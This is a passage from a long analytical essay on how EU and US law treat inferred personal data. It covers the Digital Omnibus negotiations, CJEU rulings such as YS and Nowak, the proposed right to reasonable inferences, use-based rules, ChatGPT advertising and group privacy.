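Some replies to the Omnibus help the bookshop more than others. Several concern whether the EU may narrow the law at all. The group noyb argues that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights fixes a minimum definition of personal data, and that the leaked Article 9 would breach Convention 108, a European treaty on data protection. If that is correct, the Commission needs a different solution, but the grocer still does not know whether to ask for consent. The digital-rights network EDRi published a warning from more than 130 civil society groups and unions. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that they called the Omnibus the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted. This does not help the grocer either, because even a large rollback can remove an unworkable rule.

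A better objection is that the leaked draft protected the wrong people. Article 9 would have protected someone who announced that she had cancer, but not someone who kept it secret until a company inferred it. One woman whose case noyb handled had lost a pregnancy she had never mentioned online. Advertisers inferred the pregnancy and went on showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. This is a strong reason to keep inferences within Article 9, but it leaves open how a bookshop that infers nothing should comply.

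noyb responds directly to the workability argument about the definition of personal data. If the test depended on each organisation's likely methods, regulators would have to decide whether an organisation would or could use a given technique before they knew whether the GDPR applied. For some techniques, noyb thinks a bank never would, Google might, and a small firm probably could not. The person concerned would be in a worse position than the regulator, because she would have no right to ask for the information that might prove her rights existed. The narrower definition could therefore be unworkable too.

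The law professor Hannah Ruschemeier concedes in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025) that Article 9 is hard to apply. She writes that it makes little sense to treat a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital like the health profiles that Meta or Google can build. But the leaked draft would not have made compliance easier for a small care provider, whose records reveal illness directly, while large platforms could have kept inferring the same facts outside Article 9. She favours duties that vary with risk, a position closer to Purtova's than to the Commission's.

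The data-protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, issued a joint opinion in response in February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Commission had by then abandoned the change to Article 9's scope, so this objection did not affect the bookshop. But the authorities welcomed a new exception for biometric checks that stay under the user's control, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

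The European Law Institute itself offers the most promising answer. It would apply Article 9 to data "inherently and specifically linked" to a sensitive trait, such as a health record, and to any processing whose purpose is to record or infer such a trait or to treat people differently because of it. The bookshop could then sell its books without explicit consent, while the advertiser and the Austrian postal service would still need an exception. The proposal is weaker against software that never names the trait. A system that shows baby products to people who resemble earlier buyers may have the same effect as Target's score, but its owner could say it had no purpose related to pregnancy. The proposal would also give less protection when an organisation publishes revealing data for an unrelated reason, as in OT.

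### The negotiations

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must both agree to the Omnibus. The Council moved first, with a compromise text dated 20 February 2026 that removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council's agreed position of 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

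The idea behind the new definition has partly survived. In May, according to Barczentewicz, the Council's text still had a recital under which organisations should judge identifiability by their own "actual" capabilities. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that a draft of 2 October still allowed pseudonymised data to count as non-personal for some recipients. The May text also replaced the Commission's proposed power to set criteria for pseudonymisation with an opinion from the EDPB. Barczentewicz objects that this lets the regulators define the limits of their own jurisdiction. The objection has some force, because courts generally will not review the EDPB's non-binding opinions, though they can overrule a regulator that applies one in a particular case.

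Germany instead proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as low-risk. This would be simple for an exempt bookshop, but it would remove protection from anything the bookshop inferred. Stroebele Romero reports that observers considered the proposal unrealistic.

Parliament has not yet settled its position on the reform, and the two members who share the work have very different views. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said in July that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda". A joint draft report published on 25 June largely preserved the GDPR safeguards proposed in an earlier committee draft, but other members have since tabled more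 than 1,500 amendments.

noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded over 1,000 of these and found that the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, had done most to reduce privacy, partly by seeking to limit the law's scope. noyb is a campaigning organisation, but its grades suggest that a narrower definition could return. Parliament aims to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council.

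## The view that people need rights over the conclusions drawn about them

The argument over the Digital Omnibus is about which data the law covers. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, think this matters less than what rights people have over that data. They accept that inferred data can be personal data, but they argue that people have much weaker rights over it than over data they supplied themselves, and call it "economy class" personal data. Data-protection law limits how a bank may obtain a customer's income and address, but does little to regulate how the bank infers from them that she is a bad risk. Wachter and Mittelstadt want a right to have that inference justified.

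Their case starts from two rulings that predate the GDPR's application, one about asylum files and the other about an accountancy exam.

### An asylum file

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. For each application, an immigration officer wrote a "minute", an internal document giving the reasons for the proposed decision. It contained the applicant's name, nationality, religion and similar details, the applicant's statements, and an assessment of those statements against the law, called the legal analysis. The legal analysis could run from a few sentences to several pages and might include the officer's view of whether the applicant was telling the truth.

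Until July 2009 the ministry gave applicants the minute if they asked. It stopped because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers were writing less down. YS, whose application had failed, received only a summary of the personal data in the minute. The ministry had given another applicant, M, a permit on grounds other than refugee status without explaining why, and M hoped to find the reason in the minute.

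The CJEU held that the facts about an applicant were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. People have a right of access so that they can check whether data about them is accurate and lawfully used. The Court thought that opening up the analysis would instead give them access to government documents, which was not the directive's purpose. It also held that a full, intelligible summary of the personal data was enough. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had compared the analysis to the reasoning behind calling someone obese, which is not a fact about the person even though the description may be.

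If the same approach applied to a credit score, a borrower could check the income and postcode that went into it but not the reasoning that connected them to the result. The Court did not say whether the result itself was personal data, though Wachter and Mittelstadt find it inconceivable that it would not be. In *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*, Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) found the judgment disappointing at first glance but thought it still gave asylum applicants sufficient grounds to obtain their minutes in future.

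### An exam script

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times. In May 2010 he asked the institute that set the exam for all the data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner declined to investigate. Three Irish courts ruled against him before the Supreme Court referred the case to the CJEU.

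In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU took a broader view than it had in *YS*. It accepted that opinions and assessments can be personal data, and applied the same three-part test the regulators had used in 2007. The examiner's comments met every part because they were about Nowak's performance, served to evaluate it and could affect his career.

But the Court limited what Nowak could correct. It judged accuracy by the purpose for which the institute had collected the data, and a wrong answer is accurate evidence of what a candidate knew on the day. Nowak could demand a correction if the institute had mixed up two scripts or lost part of his, or if the comments did not record what the examiner really thought. The Court did not list a comment that accurately recorded a mistaken opinion among the errors he could have corrected. It said he might be able to have the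 script and comments erased once nobody could challenge the result. It also said that the exam questions were not his personal data.

Wachter and Mittelstadt compare the exam questions to a statistical model. When a doctor records a patient's height as 166 centimetres, the measurement is data about her, but it gives her no rights over the metric system. Similarly, a borrower has rights over her score but not over the formula used to calculate it.

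They also conclude that people cannot correct an assessment under data-protection law even if it is objectively wrong. That goes further than the judgment, in which the Court gave only examples of errors that people could correct. Its purpose test can also help a borrower. If a lender infers her income to find out what she earns, a wrong figure is inaccurate for that purpose. The test helps her much less against an opinion such as "high-risk borrower", because the record is accurate as long as the lender holds that opinion.

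### Six rights compared

The table compares a borrower's GDPR rights over a phone number she typed into a form with her rights over a credit score the lender calculated itself.

| Right | Phone number she supplied | Score the lender inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The lender must state its purposes when it collects the number | No new duty arises when the lender calculates the score |
| Access | She can get a copy | She can ask for a copy, but the lender may plead trade secrecy |
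| Rectification | She can show that the number is wrong | Straightforward for a fact that she can disprove, doubtful for a prediction or opinion |
| Erasure | Available if, for example, the lender no longer needs the number | Same grounds, but the lender may argue that it paid to create the score |
| Objection | Always succeeds against direct marketing; for some other uses, the lender's interests may prevail | Same rule |
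| Portability | She can take the number to another company in a reusable form, if the lender relies on consent or a contract | Not covered |

The gap in notice arises because the GDPR has one article for data a controller collects from the person and another for data it obtains elsewhere. Neither covers a score the lender calculates itself. If the lender bought the score from an agency, it would normally have to inform her within a month, but it would only have to name the category of data. In either case, she may know that the lender meant to assess her credit without knowing what it concluded.

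A borrower can ask for access to her data, which regulators say includes inferred data. But access must not harm the rights of others, including their trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think it is safe to assume that this includes inferred data. One scholar they cite counts predictions of a customer's creditworthiness and life expectancy as trade secrets. The European Data Protection Supervisor had asked legislators to guarantee people's access to their data in the directive's articles, but they put it only in a recital. Since the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling in 2025, a company can no longer defeat a request just by declaring its method secret, but the borrower still has to bring the complaint.

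The "economy class" label fits the rights to erasure and objection less well, because they apply to inferred and disclosed data on the same terms. Some commentators argue that what a company spent on making an inference should outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that nearly every company could make this argument, which would render the right meaningless. The right to object would let a European customer who learned of a pregnancy score like Target's stop its use for direct marketing without giving a reason. A borrower has less protection. She cannot object if the lender relies on a contract, and a lender that relies on its legitimate interests can refuse by showing "compelling legitimate grounds", which the GDPR does not define. The exclusion of inferences from the right to portability matters least. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves consider it sensible, since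 that right exists to help people switch between competing services.

The GDPR also lets people contest some fully automated decisions, and the SCHUFA ruling extended this protection to many credit scores. But a borrower who contests a refusal needs to point to a rule the lender broke. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that, outside areas such as discrimination law, there is often no rule about what a private company may conclude from data it obtained lawfully.

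### The proposed right

The right to reasonable inferences would supply such a rule for "high-risk" inferences. An inference would be high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is very likely to do so in future. It would also be high-risk if a controller uses it for an important decision and nobody can readily verify it because it is a prediction or an opinion. Important decisions are those with legal or similarly significant effects, whether a person or a machine makes them. Either condition is enough in the article, but Wachter and Mittelstadt's shorter version for an Oxford law blog joins the two conditions with "and", which would cover far fewer cases. They consider that option in the article and conclude that the threshold may be too high.

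Before using such inferences on a large scale, the controller would have to justify:

1. why the data is a relevant and acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

A company would also have to disclose any heavy reliance on proxies for sensitive traits, such as postcodes that indicate ethnicity, and any counterintuitive link between the data and the conclusion. The words "on a large scale" let companies experiment first, which they must do to test whether a method is reliable.

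Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as inaccurate or unreasonable and supply further information. She can prove that she owns her home if a company wrongly infers that she doesn't, but if it predicts that she will default within five years, she can only try to persuade it to change its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to leave the decision with the company, so it could listen to her and still keep its prediction.

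### A lender reads a phone

Suppose a nurse who works nights applies for a loan through an app that reads her call log and battery history. Because of her shifts, she makes most of her calls after midnight, and she often lets the battery run flat. Past borrowers with this pattern defaulted more often, so the software marks her as a poor risk and the lender turns her down.

The inference is high-risk because it is an unverifiable prediction that decides whether she gets a loan. The lender would first have to defend its use of the call log, which shows whom she calls and when. Frequent calls abroad might also be a proxy for ethnic origin, and the lender would have to disclose that it used a known proxy. The second requirement is easier to meet because creditworthiness is plainly relevant to lending, though using the same score to decide whom to hire would be harder to defend. To meet the third,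 the lender could test its predictions on past borrowers whose records it had not used to build the model.

Under current law, the nurse could probably demand an explanation and learn that her late calls counted against her. The proposed right would also require the lender to justify counting them. She could then send her shift roster and payslips. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect such exchanges to help both sides, because lenders want accurate assessments too. That expectation is realistic for a large mortgage. On a small loan, reading her payslips might cost the lender more than it would earn in interest.

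### Reliable on average

A reliability test can still miss that a model is less accurate for some groups. For example, a model might assess 10,000 loan applicants who would all repay. Of these, 9,000 have their own phone, and 1,000 share one with relatives, so their phone records mix several people's habits. The model wrongly rejects 5% of the first group (450 people) and 40% of the second (400 people).

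The lending model accepts 91.5% of good borrowers overall, which a regulator might consider reliable. But people who share phones make up 47% of the good borrowers it refuses, compared with 10% of all good borrowers.

Wachter and Mittelstadt call for minimum testing thresholds before and after a system goes into use, but they do not say that the system must meet them for each group. A duty to report error rates by group would reveal the problem if the lender knew which borrowers shared a phone, but it may never have asked. To check that it was treating borrowers fairly by religion or ethnicity, it would need special-category data about them. Small groups are also hard to measure. In a sample of 20 people, chance can make a true error rate of 10% look like 20%.

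A right to challenge the result helps only those who use it. Someone who shares a phone can explain her own record, but she cannot see that hundreds of others were refused for the same reason. The proposal would protect such groups much better if it required lenders to look for them before launch.

### Accurate but intrusive

A more reliable model can be worse for people who want to keep something private, because it may be more likely to infer it. A retailer that had to prove its pregnancy score reliable might collect more data about its customers to improve the score. A right to correct errors would not help a teenager whose pregnancy the retailer had inferred correctly.

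Wachter and Mittelstadt partly meet this objection by requiring an inference to be acceptable as well as reliable. The harm to privacy would have to be proportionate to the benefit, so a retailer could fail the test even with a perfectly accurate model. They warn, for instance, that inferring a gambling or alcohol addiction to target advertisements may harm the person.

This makes acceptability the most important part of the proposal, and also the hardest to apply. Statisticians can measure an error rate, but they have no similar way to decide whether a call log is too intimate a basis for a small loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt would not leave that judgment to companies alone. They suggest it could be part of the impact assessments the GDPR already requires for risky processing, if outsiders reviewed those assessments. They also reject customers' expectations as the standard, because a practice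 can become normal without being justified.

Privacy regulators may not be the right judges either. Wachter and Mittelstadt agree with the Court that it would be odd for these regulators to re-mark exams or decide immigration cases, which have their own appeal procedures, but they point out that people assessed by private companies often have no such procedure. A financial regulator could provide one for loans, and they favour working out the details sector by sector, though someone judged by a shop or a dating app may then wait a long time for rules that cover her.

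### Rulings and laws since 2019

Some of the article's complaints are now out of date. In 2019 lawyers still disagreed about whether data is sensitive only if a company intends to infer a sensitive trait and can do so reliably. The Court has since held that intention is irrelevant, and in OT and Lindenapotheke it applied Article 9 to indirect and uncertain inferences. In January 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, it held that people can usually learn exactly who received their data. The article had expected them to learn only the categories of recipient. That May, in a case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court held that a "copy" under the GDPR means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. None of these rulings sets a general requirement that inferences be reasonable, so the central argument for the new right still applies.

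Germany had a similar requirement for scoring before the article appeared. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe how, from 2010, its data-protection act required companies that scored people to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. Companies could not base a score on an address alone, and had to tell people if they used addresses at all. That section is no longer in force. Germany kept much of it in a new act in 2018, but the German court that referred the SCHUFA case doubted whether EU law allowed such a national rule.

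The EU has since adopted parts of the idea for credit. Its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their finances. A lender would struggle to justify using a call log under that standard. The directive also bans the use of special-category data and information from social networks. If the assessment is automated, the borrower can demand an explanation and a human review, although the lender carries out the review.

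The AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing the problem of groups about whom software draws inaccurate conclusions. It classes most software for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires the developer to use data that suitably represents the people the software will assess. Where appropriate, the developer must also tell the lender how well the system performs for particular groups, but does not have to tell the borrowers. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

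## The view that law should regulate uses and harms

Wachter and Mittelstadt would make a company justify a high-risk inference before relying on it. Other scholars would mostly regulate what the company does with the inference, rather than the inference itself. A firm that guesses a woman is pregnant can send her a coupon, or it can sell the guess to an employer who doesn't want to hire pregnant women. On this view, the law should regulate the sale far more strictly than the coupon.

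### Solove's case against categories

The argument starts from Solove's two objections to existing law: people cannot consent to inferences they cannot foresee, and legal protection for special categories of data fails because sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data. He adds that most people never read privacy notices. Even a careful reader would now learn little from one, because software finds patterns that humans do not see.

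Solove cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred traits from data. He also writes that researchers used Facebook likes to identify people's race 95% of the time and their party 85% of the time, and to infer drug use with 65% accuracy. These figures match those Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2013, which measure how often a model could tell apart two people from different groups, such as a Democrat and a Republican. Guessing at random would score 50% on this test, so 65% for drug use is a weak result. None of the figures is the share of real users the model would label correctly. Staab and colleagues' tests of language models support Solove's general point better.

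In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) called the sensitive data approach "a dead end". He argued that the categories are arbitrary and blurred at the edges, and that if they cover everything that hints at a sensitive trait, most organisations are already breaking the law. Critics of the CJEU also object to that breadth, but they would narrow Article 9. Solove would instead make a company's duties proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or passing on data, whatever kind of data it is. A bookshop could then deliver political books without special formalities, but would face strict rules if it sold a list of the buyers.

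The proposal has part of the problem it is meant to solve. If nobody knows in advance what software can infer from a set of data, a company cannot reliably judge the risk of collecting it. The company can judge the risk much better once somebody has made the inference and wants to act on it. This favours rules about uses over rules about risk in general.

Aggarwal (2024) supports a similar approach for a different reason. The same inference may invade someone's privacy and later benefit her, so strict limits on inferring would prevent some benefits. For example, the call log that counted against the night-shift nurse might help someone with no credit history get a loan. Aggarwal does not offer this approach as the only solution, and thinks it may suit some parts of the economy better than others.

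### The inference economy

Keeping her due date private did little to protect a Target customer, because Target could apply to her what it had learned from women who disclosed theirs. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, gives a general account of this practice. In an inference economy, organisations find patterns in many people's pooled data and use them to judge others, who may not appear in the original data. She calls the result "information that might be about you". Laws that give each person control over her own data do not address it, because the pooled data may no longer identify anyone.

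Solow-Niederman therefore looks at three parties: the people, the organisations that collect their data, and the organisations that process it to draw inferences. Paul Ohm, who reviewed a draft of the article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, gives Clearview AI as an example of the third. Clearview copied photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo and built a facial-recognition service for the police. It had no dealings with the people it identified, so a rule about customers' consent would do little to restrain it.

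Her remedies apply earlier than Solove's. She suggests that regulators could look harder at mergers that give a company more computing power, and that Facebook could have used an American anti-hacking law against Clearview's copying. Such measures could stop a harmful system before it is used on anyone. They could also stop useful research, and Ohm notes that the draft leaves the difficult question of how to separate harmful inference from science for later work.

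### Four rules in force

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports about a person's creditworthiness, character or "mode of living" that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide on credit, insurance or a job. People may obtain such a report only for a purpose the Act permits, and an employer also needs the applicant's written permission. A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell her and name the agency that supplied it. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to check it and must delete anything it cannot verify, so she does not have to prove the entry false.

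Whether the Act applies depends on the intended use. Spokeo, a people-search website, compiled profiles of millions of Americans and marketed them to recruiters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action because of that marketing, and Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012. The Act would generally not cover the same profile if it were sold to a curious neighbour.

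The FTC can also act against unfair business practices in general, but it must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. In December 2024 it accused the location-data company Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion, drawn from their phones' locations. Under the settlement, Gravy may not sell or use data about visits to sensitive places, with exceptions such as national security. Gravy did not admit the allegations, and the order does not bind its competitors.

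Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data is exempt. A regulator has to show only that the system infers one of these traits from individuals' biometric data, not that anyone was injured. The ban covers the inference itself, whatever the company does with it afterwards, because legislators decided in advance that no ordinary use would be acceptable. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover a chatbot that infers the same traits from what a user writes, although the GDPR does.

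Maryland's new rule is the simplest. From 1 October 2026, the state bans food retailers from using consumers' personal data to charge them different prices, according to The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others’ secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026). It should make no difference whether the retailer inferred something sensitive or whether the inference was correct. But someone has to show that two shoppers paid different prices because of personal data. Shoppers can find the price difference by comparing receipts, but the evidence of its cause is in the retailer's software.

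The table shows how the American rules apply when a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant.

| What the broker does next | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| Helps a shop choose coupons for her | None specifically; the FTC would have to prove substantial injury |
| Sells the inference to an employer who is screening applicants | The employer needs her written permission, and must tell her if it rejects her because of the report |
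| Helps a Maryland supermarket charge her more for food | Maryland bans the supermarket's pricing |
| Sells the inference to all comers | The FTC could call the sale unfair, as it did with Gravy |

Some state laws, such as California's and Colorado's, add rights over the inference itself. In Europe the broker would very likely need an exception to Article 9 before it did any of these things. The AI Act's biometric ban would not apply, because purchases are not biometric data and pregnancy is not one of the attributes the ban lists.

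### Advertisements in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, OpenAI had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That day's expansion added 14 countries in Latin America, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). Only users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan see the ads.

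According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads based on the topic and intent of the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the audience the advertiser has asked for. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use the user's past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of her, and the ads she has clicked or hidden. She can see and delete the topics OpenAI uses to choose her ads. On the free plan she can also refuse all ads, but then she gets fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

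OpenAI also infers users' ages, to avoid showing ads to anyone under 18. Where this prediction is available, its signals include the user's stated age, the times of day she is active, the age of the account and the topics she discusses. A rule about uses could distinguish this system, which is meant to protect children, from Target's, while a rule against inferring attributes would cover both.

OpenAI does not accept political advertising or allow ads near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". These promises are mainly about where ads appear. On the same page, OpenAI does not promise to ignore a chat about an illness when choosing an ad for a later, unrelated chat. Meta made a broader promise in October 2025, when it announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads. It said it would not base ads on conversations about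 religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, a list that closely follows Article 9.

Whether OpenAI personalises ads also depends on where users live. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it would bring ads to 31 European countries in August, but it does not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It gives no reason on the help page, but a likely one is the CJEU's ruling that Meta could not justify personalised advertising by its own legitimate interests. OpenAI mentions no similar exception for India, Brazil or Egypt, where advertisers can buy space themselves, according to *Ads Manager Availability*.

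Advertisers do not see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. This removes much of the risk that an employer or a relative will learn what a user discussed, but an advertiser that asked to appear beside conversations about debt can still guess something about anyone who clicks through to its website. The FTC's general power is the only American rule above that clearly covers that guess, and the FTC would have to prove that the guess was likely to cause substantial injury.

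### Injuries that leave no trace

That can be difficult even when an inference is false and serious. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people TransUnion had flagged the same way. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alert, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to businesses in the period at issue. The other 6,332 had similar alerts in their files but, in the Court's view, had suffered no concrete harm from them.

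The ruling limits private lawsuits in federal courts, but regulators can still act. The FTC nevertheless met a similar obstacle when it sued the data broker Kochava in 2022 for selling location data that could show visits to clinics and places of worship. A judge dismissed the first complaint because the FTC had shown that injuries were possible but not that they were likely. The judge also reasoned that such data reveals sensitive facts only by inference, and that the inferences are often unreliable. The FTC added detail, and in 2024 the judge let the case go ahead. The CJEU took nearly the opposite approach in Lindenapotheke, where an inference only had to be probable and nobody had to show that a customer had been harmed.

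Grant (2026), in *Your Digital Doppelgänger*, traces the difficulty to privacy law's development around disclosure. Courts usually ask whether someone improperly collected information or revealed it to the wrong people, and an inference may involve neither. Credit-reporting law partly solves the problem of proof by requiring a notice whenever a report leads to a refusal. But when software never shows someone a job advertisement, there is no refusal to trigger a notice, and she doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

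### Audits that need inferred traits

Researchers can sometimes detect discrimination that no individual can see. They buy two job advertisements, aim both at the same audience and compare who sees each one. The comparison requires knowing the viewers' race or sex. Platforms and auditors often lack that information, so they infer it from other data.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what errors in those inferences do to an audit. Suppose an auditor targets 30,000 people, half of them Black and half white. Of the people who see the first advertisement, 60% are Black; for the second the figure is 40%. The true gap is 20 percentage points. Now suppose the auditor's software gets one person in five wrong in each group. It will count the share of Black viewers of the first advertisement as

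0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,

and of the second as 0.44. The gap has shrunk to 12 points. If each advertisement reached 100 people, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points less than 1% of the time, but a gap of 12 points about 9% of the time. The auditor might well conclude that nothing was wrong.

Imana and colleagues found that uncorrected errors in inferred race make auditors miss bias. They devised a correction that adjusts for the expected error and makes the audit more sensitive, but an auditor can estimate that error only if she already knows the race of some people.

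A total ban on inferring race would make such audits impossible wherever people have not stated their race. It would also undo at least one remedy. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case about discrimination in housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system that narrows the gap between the people an advertiser targets and those who see the ad. To measure that gap by race, Meta estimates its users' race. This is the best argument for regulating uses, because an estimate that helps reduce discrimination here would be unlawful if used to hide a flat from Black tenants. Broader laws can make exceptions, so it is not decisive against them. The AI Act, for example, lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

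### Harms that nobody has listed

A rule against harmful uses can cover only harms that someone has already noticed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit, insurance and jobs because Americans had seen what bad reports could do in those areas. The FTC's location cases emphasize clinics and churches for similar reasons. Dangers also differ by country. Indians can often guess a person's caste from a surname, but caste is missing from the AI Act's list of banned biometric inferences, from OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics and from Meta's list.

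The severity of a known harm also varies. Iraq made same-sex relations punishable by 10 to 15 years in prison in 2024, and is among the countries where OpenAI lets advertisers buy ad space themselves. A German user whose chats suggest that he is gay might find an advertisement embarrassing. If the police gained access to an Iraqi user's account, the same inference could help convict him.

Solove could fairly answer that a fixed list of sensitive traits has the same gaps, and that a regulator free to consider any harm could add caste immediately. But the regulator would still need evidence of harm. In a country where few people have studied the effects of inference, it would have less evidence than the FTC had against Kochava, and even the FTC's first complaint failed. Article 9, by contrast, covers sexual orientation without requiring proof that its discovery would cause harm.

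## The view that protection should attach to groups

Most of the rules and proposals described so far protect people individually. But as Target's use of its baby registry showed, one person's disclosure can reduce another's privacy. Some scholars conclude that the law should protect groups or whole communities as well as individuals, though they disagree about what that means.

### When one user in twenty discloses

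In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) gives the example of Facebook, where the minority of users who state their sexual orientation provide enough data to predict everyone else's. Suppose, similarly, that a social network has a million users, 10% of whom belong to a minority religion, and that a representative 5% of users state their religion on their profiles. Members of the minority are much more likely than others to follow a certain singer.

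| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| State their religion | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| State it and follow the singer | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Do not state their religion | 95,000 | 855,000 |
| Do not state it but follow the singer | 57,000 | 34,200 |

Of the 4,800 followers who state their religion, 3,000 (62.5%) belong to the minority. If the network assigns the minority religion to all the other followers, it exposes 57,000 people who never disclosed their faith and mislabels 34,200 others.

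One person can do almost nothing about this. If a follower from the minority deletes her profile, the network's estimate becomes 2,999 out of 4,799, which is still 62.5%. Even if nine in ten of the people who disclosed had refused, the network could usually have estimated the figure to within about four percentage points.

The calculation assumes that people who keep their religion private otherwise behave like those who state it, but they may be more careful. If only 30% of them followed the singer, the network would expose 28,500 people instead of 57,000 but still mislabel 34,200.

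### Group privacy

In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) distinguish "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' individual privacy, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole. Floridi explains the difference with a pile of books. The pile is flammable because each book is, but it can be too heavy to lift even though every book is light. He thinks a group's right to privacy can be like the weight of the pile. A nation's right to self-determination already works this way, since the nation holds it and no single citizen does.

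A hypothetical case by Nathaniel Raymond, another contributor, shows how a group can be harmed even when nobody has published data about any of its members. A UN agency publishes a map showing which camps for displaced people have grown fastest, and leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. A charity then writes online that it is helping such children at an unnamed camp, the one with the most new arrivals. An armed group combines the two, attacks the camp and abducts the children. Neither publication contains personal data, so a law about personal data would not cover either.

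The editors concede that group privacy currently has almost no legal force. The European Court of Human Rights usually requires an individual victim, although it has accepted some claims about mass surveillance brought in the general interest.

### Predictive privacy

In Mühlhoff's account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, if the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. The violation does not depend on anyone being mistreated as part of a group. An employer who rejects an applicant because software predicts depression has violated her predictive privacy even if the prediction is right.

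Mühlhoff contrasts this with Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences, which he says would protect people only from inaccurate predictions. That understates their proposal, which also requires an inference to be acceptable. But it would still let a company use a prediction it had justified, and Mühlhoff objects to inferring something about an individual from a statistic about a group. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, but treating Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case.

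Mühlhoff also wants to protect the community before anyone makes a prediction, by regulating how companies train models. The social network could delete the names from its 50,000 profiles and learn the same pattern from the rest. He argues that the resulting model, like anonymised data, falls outside the GDPR. He would allow companies to use such data and models only for approved purposes, such as health research or spam filtering. Affected groups could demand information about a model and have it corrected or deleted. A person's consent would be valid only if the consequences fell on nobody else.

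The CJEU's rulings on credit scores and sensitive data, most of them later than Mühlhoff's article, address some of his complaints about how companies use predictions but do much less about how they train models. However, the EDPB said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so some models fall within the GDPR. His limit on consent is the most radical part of the proposal. Almost any disclosure helps to predict something about somebody else, so very little consent would remain valid, and much would depend on who wrote the list of approved purposes.

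### Adam, Ben and the water company

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) distinguishes people's "vertical" relations with the companies that collect their data from their "horizontal" relations with others who resemble them. She would leave choices about data governance to democratic institutions.

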